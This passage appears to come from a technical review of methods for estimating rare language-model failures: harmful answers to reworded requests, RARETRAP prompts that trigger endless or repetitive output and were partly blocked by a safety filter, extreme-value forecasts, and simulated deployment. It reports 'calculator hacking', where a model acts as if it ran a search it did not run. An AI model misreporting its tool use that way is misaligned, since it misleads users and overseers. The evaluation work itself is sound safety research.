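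Angell and colleagues mix the two models' token probabilities so that the altered model can write everything the original can. But the importance weight is multiplied by a new factor at each token, so it can still become enormous. If the original contributes half of the mixture at every token, each token can at most double the weight, and the limit after 100 tokens is about 10³⁰. The researchers therefore let the original model take over after a chosen number of tokens, because the tokens it writes don't change the weight. If it takes over after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 1,024.

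Importance sampling has a clear advantage over splitting when the first few tokens need to change. If the opening words determine whether a model refuses, sampling from an altered model can make the rare opening common, while splitting needs the original model to produce it by chance.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The evidence is weakest for the rarest events, because each reference value comes from only 10,000 samples, which gives one expected hit at a probability of 10⁻⁴. The main comparison also leaves out requests with no hits in those samples. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ therefore has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value is at least ten times too high. On toxic stories, by contrast, the variance was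 larger than for direct sampling, so the method's performance may depend heavily on how well the altered model suits the task.

Yang and colleagues adjust a copy of the model's weights by gradient descent. They use a smooth substitute for the event, so they don't need to collect examples of it first. A second part of the objective keeps the copy close to the original. Otherwise, the copy could concentrate on a few easily found texts and neglect the rest. The algorithm strengthens or weakens this part according to how uneven the importance weights become.

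They tested this on more than 300 events, using GPT-2 and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. The simplest kind of event depends on whether certain tokens appear. For these events, at probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation for training. After training, GPT-2 needed only 128 samples per estimate. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

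This is much stronger evidence for very rare events than the twofold gain from Weighted Ensemble, although the two methods have not been compared on the same events. The method behind it also depends on a smooth substitute for the event. The model's probabilities provide one for a small set of tokens, but it is harder to find one for a judgment about a whole answer. Weighted Ensemble needs only a score for the finished text and some way to group partial texts. It can run without access to activations if a service lets testers continue a partial answer, but then it has to rely on the event's score, and using that score did worse than direct sampling on the toxic stories.

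Each of these estimates applies to one prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude.

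## Rare behaviour across prompts: subset simulation on black-box language models

To estimate how often a model misbehaves across prompts, we need a probability distribution over prompts. Splitting also needs a way to change a prompt slightly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) gets both from a Gaussian vector. Its method, RARETRAP, draws 200 independent standard normal numbers, converts them into a short text by a fixed rule, sends the text to the model under test and scores the answer. Subset simulation then runs on the 200 numbers, much as it does in the Gaussian problem with 1,000 inputs. The tester only has to send prompts and read answers, so the method also works on commercial models.

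Eshra and colleagues measured two behaviors that waste computation. The first is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The second is extreme repetition, with the score

r = 1 − D₂D₃D₄,

where Dₙ is the share of the answer's n-token sequences that are distinct. An answer with no repeated pairs, triples or quadruples scores 0. The rare event is a score of at least 0.99, which an answer reaches if, for example, only about a fifth of its sequences of each length are distinct.

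### From 200 numbers to a prompt

The conversion uses the token embeddings of a second model, called the surrogate. An embedding is the vector that represents a token at a language model's input. Let μ be the average of the surrogate's embeddings and C their covariance matrix. The prompt has 40 positions, and position ℓ gets the point

e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z,

where z is the vector of 200 numbers. The calculation has four steps:

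1. The matrix R_ℓ rotates z, in a different way for each position.
2. The matrix Q places the rotated vector in the embedding space, which often has thousands of dimensions.
3. C^(1/2) stretches the result along the directions in which real embeddings vary most, and adding μ centers it on them.
4. The algorithm replaces the point with the surrogate token whose embedding is nearest.

The 40 tokens form the prompt. The program draws Q and the rotations at random once and keeps them fixed, so the same z always gives the same text.

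The prompts are mostly meaningless strings of characters from several scripts, and the geometry may be partly responsible. If the surrogate's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, Q spans only 200 of them, and the points lie about √(200/4,096), or 22%, as far from μ as a typical token. The nearest token to a point this close to the average is usually also close to the average, regardless of its meaning. Eshra and colleagues derive a scaling factor that would restore the full spread on average, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

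### One run

For the open model OLMo-3-7B, with its own embeddings as the surrogate, the run went as follows:

1. The algorithm drew 1,000 vectors and collected 1,000 answers. The longest tenth had at least 479 tokens, which became the first level.
2. From each of these 100 vectors, it made nine component-wise Metropolis moves, keeping a new vector only if the answer to its prompt had at least 479 tokens. This took 900 more answers.
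3. The longest tenth of the new population had at least 992 tokens, so the algorithm repeated the moves at that level.
4. In the third population, 38.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 3.85 × 10⁻³, after 2,800 answers.

Each move proposes a uniform random change to each of the 200 numbers. The maximum change starts at 1, and the algorithm adjusts it between levels, aiming to accept 30% of moves.

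### Estimates for twelve models

The table shows the estimates for ten open models. One surrogate is Qwen3-0.6B for every model. The other is the tested model itself, except for Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, where it is Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Model | 20,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 tokens, other surrogate | Repetition, Qwen3-0.6B | Repetition, other surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
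| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.385 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.160 | 0.350 | 0.225 | 0.455 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 0.305 | 0.064 | 0.485 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.016 | 0.0039 | 0.023 | 0.0073 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.0093 | 0.545 | 0.018 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 0.0033 | 0.0061 | 0.0004 |
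| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.0013 | 0.0067 | 0.057 | 0.0061 |

Changing the surrogate changes some estimates by a factor of nearly 60 and can reverse a comparison between models. When each model uses its own embeddings, Nemotron-Nano-9B gives very long answers about 30 times as often as Mistral-7B, but with the common surrogate it does so only about a tenth as often as Mistral. Models can therefore be compared only when they receive the same prompts.

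The surrogate for the commercial models was Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens with an estimated probability of 0.013. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated probability was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ of reaching 20,000 tokens at high reasoning effort, and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ of reaching 6,000 tokens at medium effort. The commercial figures average over both prompts and answers, because the commercial models sample their answers at random, whereas the open models always chose the most likely token. The commercial figures also reflect the effect of the provider's safeguards. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude and about 30% of those at the fourth level.

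### What 200 evaluations can measure

Eshra and colleagues report that the method can estimate a probability with as few as 200 evaluations. In these cases the estimate comes from direct sampling. Each run begins with 200 random prompts, and if at least 20 trigger the event, the algorithm reports the fraction that did and stops. This happened in 16 of the 40 estimates for open models. The relative standard deviation of such an estimate is 21% for a probability of 0.1 and 10% for a probability of 0.35. When all 200 prompts trigger the event, as with Phi-4-reasoning, we can be 95% confident that the true probability is at least 98.5%.

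For a rarer event, 200 evaluations give only a rough estimate even under ideal conditions. If p = 10⁻³ and every move produced an independent sample, the last-particle algorithm could use 25 particles and about 173 replacements, for a relative standard deviation of 56%. At p = 10⁻⁹ it could use nine particles, and the relative standard deviation would be 300%.

The other 24 estimates used subset simulation, with 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations each. Most of these events are not very rare, with 22 of the 24 estimates above 10⁻³. In the OLMo run, ideal moves would give a relative standard deviation of 14%, compared with 30% for direct sampling with the same 2,800 evaluations. Direct sampling would need about 13,000 evaluations to reach 14%, so subset simulation reduces the number of evaluations by at most a factor of about five here, and correlation between the samples makes the reduction smaller.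 The potential reduction is larger for the rarest events, about 40-fold for Claude's estimate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times in each of four cases and compared the average estimate with direct sampling. The average always fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. This supports the implementation, but for fairly common events it is weak evidence that the moves work. If p = 0.018, about 18 of the first 1,000 prompts trigger the event, and all 18 are among the 100 that start chains. If the algorithm rejected every move, it would copy each of the 100 ten times, 18% of the copies would trigger the event, and the estimate would still be 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018. The moves become essential only when the event is too rare to appear in the first population. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover.

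The results with higher thresholds suggest that single estimates can be less precise than the ideal figures imply. For Qwen3-14B with the common surrogate, the estimated probability was 0.0039 at a threshold of 20,000 tokens but 0.0076 at 32,768. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, it was 0.0093 at 20,000 tokens and 0.015 at 100,000. Under a fixed prompt distribution, the true probability can't increase with the threshold. Either the estimates vary more between runs than they would with ideal moves, or the runs used different random matrices and the choice of matrices affects the result.

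### Rounding and ties

The Gaussian space restores the setting that subset simulation was designed for, but rounding to the nearest token partly undoes this. Eshra and colleagues prove that the vectors that round to the same token sequence form a convex region with flat sides. If the model always chooses the most likely token, the score is constant within each region and can jump at the boundary. Vectors in the same region therefore have tied scores, as do different prompts whose answers have the same length.

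The effect is visible in a run on Qwen3-14B with 100 numbers instead of 200. The first two levels were both 275 tokens. The second level could stay there only if at least about 90% of the answers in that population were exactly 275 tokens long, probably because one prompt or a few covered much of the space. The usual formula would still multiply the estimate by 0.1 for the second level. The run needed six populations, so the formula would have given at most 10⁻⁵, compared with 3.3 × 10⁻³ in the run with 200 numbers. Eshra and colleagues left the estimate for the 100-number run blank. They acknowledge that ties can bias the method and that their implementation doesn't correct for them.

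*An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2022) describes the same problem in power grids and other networks, where many combinations of failed components give the same performance. Its version of subset simulation varies both the number of samples and the fraction that passes at each level, so that enough samples reach the next one. RARETRAP could do the same.

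The cap on answer length also creates ties, because generation stops three tokens after the threshold. These ties are harmless, since every capped answer has already triggered the event. A cap below the threshold would make the event impossible to observe.

### Do nearby vectors give similar answers?

Splitting saves evaluations only if a small change to a promising vector is more likely to pass the next level than a fresh random draw. At the initial step size, each move produces a vector that has a correlation of about 0.88 with the old one. The move shifts the points at all 40 positions at once, and any of them may cross into another token's region. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests and found that small changes to a prompt can matter a great deal even when its meaning stays the same.

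To show that conditioning works, Eshra and colleagues compared the scores of newly accepted vectors with those of random ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, the median length rose from 323 tokens in the first population to 3,240 at the next level. But the algorithm accepts only answers above the current level, which was 1,425 tokens in the main run for this model, so the median would rise in the same way if every proposal were an unrelated random prompt, although far fewer would be accepted.

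The acceptance rate would be a better test of whether nearby vectors behave alike. At OLMo's second level, a random prompt has about a 1% chance of getting an answer of at least 992 tokens. If moves that change the prompt pass much more often than that, nearby vectors behave alike. The rate should exclude moves that round to the same 40 tokens, because these always pass. Otherwise the algorithm could reach its 30% target by taking steps too small to change the prompt.

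It is also unclear how well length works as a score. OLMo's levels went from 479 to 992 tokens and then directly to 20,000, and Eshra and colleagues observe that answers that fail to stop tend to continue to whatever limit is set. An answer that ends after 900 tokens may be no closer to an endless loop than one that ends after 100, in which case the intermediate levels do little to guide the particles.

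### A probability under a constructed distribution

The estimates describe prompts that real users would hardly ever send. Eshra and colleagues present the estimates as controlled measures for comparing models, not as measures of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

The results also depend on settings with no natural value. For Qwen3-14B with the common surrogate, increasing the prompt from 20 positions to 80 reduced the estimated probability of a 20,000-token answer from 0.010 to 0.0009. The choice of map matters even more. Eshra and colleagues replaced the map with a plain random projection that ignores the covariance of the embeddings, and compared the two on the same 100 vectors. For Nemotron-Nano-9B with its own embeddings, more than half the answers reached the cap of 20,003 tokens with the original map. With the plain projection, the median was 592 tokens and 95% of answers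 had no more than about 840.

The method may be more useful for finding failures than for measuring their frequency. One answer from Qwen3.5-9B describes the prompt as unreadable and includes a draft request for clarification, which is then repeated and revised until the answer reaches the cap. A developer could use such cases as regression tests, or retrain the model and run RARETRAP again with the same map to see whether the probability has fallen.

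Benchmark questions are another input distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses question templates, learns which versions a model is likely to get wrong, and then uses importance sampling to estimate error rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ with a relative standard error of about 1%. Direct sampling would need 10 million to 100 million questions for the same precision. The result is easier to interpret than a probability over random strings, but it applies only to questions from those templates.

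### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic start instead from a sample of plausible prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they measure the probability p of a harmful answer to each prompt and predict how high the largest p will be in a much bigger sample. They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and use extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score above ψ becomes approximately a straight line, aψ + b, for high scores. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Setting the fraction to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts.

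This implies that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst 1% of prompts have a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the worst 0.1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by 2/3. The forecast p is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 0.065 for the worst of a million.

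When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the measured value, compared with 72% across all their sample sizes. Another language model wrote the prompts, producing 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. In most experiments, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model can compute it. Angell and colleagues address the restriction to one sentence by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. Dorman and colleagues suggest combining their own estimates for single prompts with this kind of extrapolation.

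Extrapolation needs no Markov chain and no small changes to prompts, but it assumes that the line continues beyond the data. If one prompt in a million belongs to a group that almost always causes harm, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain no prompts from that group, so the ten highest scores would not reflect it. Splitting can miss a failure region in the same way. The method also assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

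### Counting failures in real conversations

The most direct way to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment is to use prompts from deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model wrote the next reply, and another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers measured the same rates in real use. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

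The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For behaviors whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, they had the right direction of change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

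Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the production system. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences between old and new conversations therefore mattered less than how accurately the simulation reproduced the software around the model. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using it gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

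Because this is direct sampling, a simulation of a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, which is a form of importance sampling. Splitting would need a move that turns one realistic conversation into a slightly different one and keeps the distribution of real conversations unchanged. A log of past conversations provides starting points, but not the moves or a formula for the probability of a new conversation.
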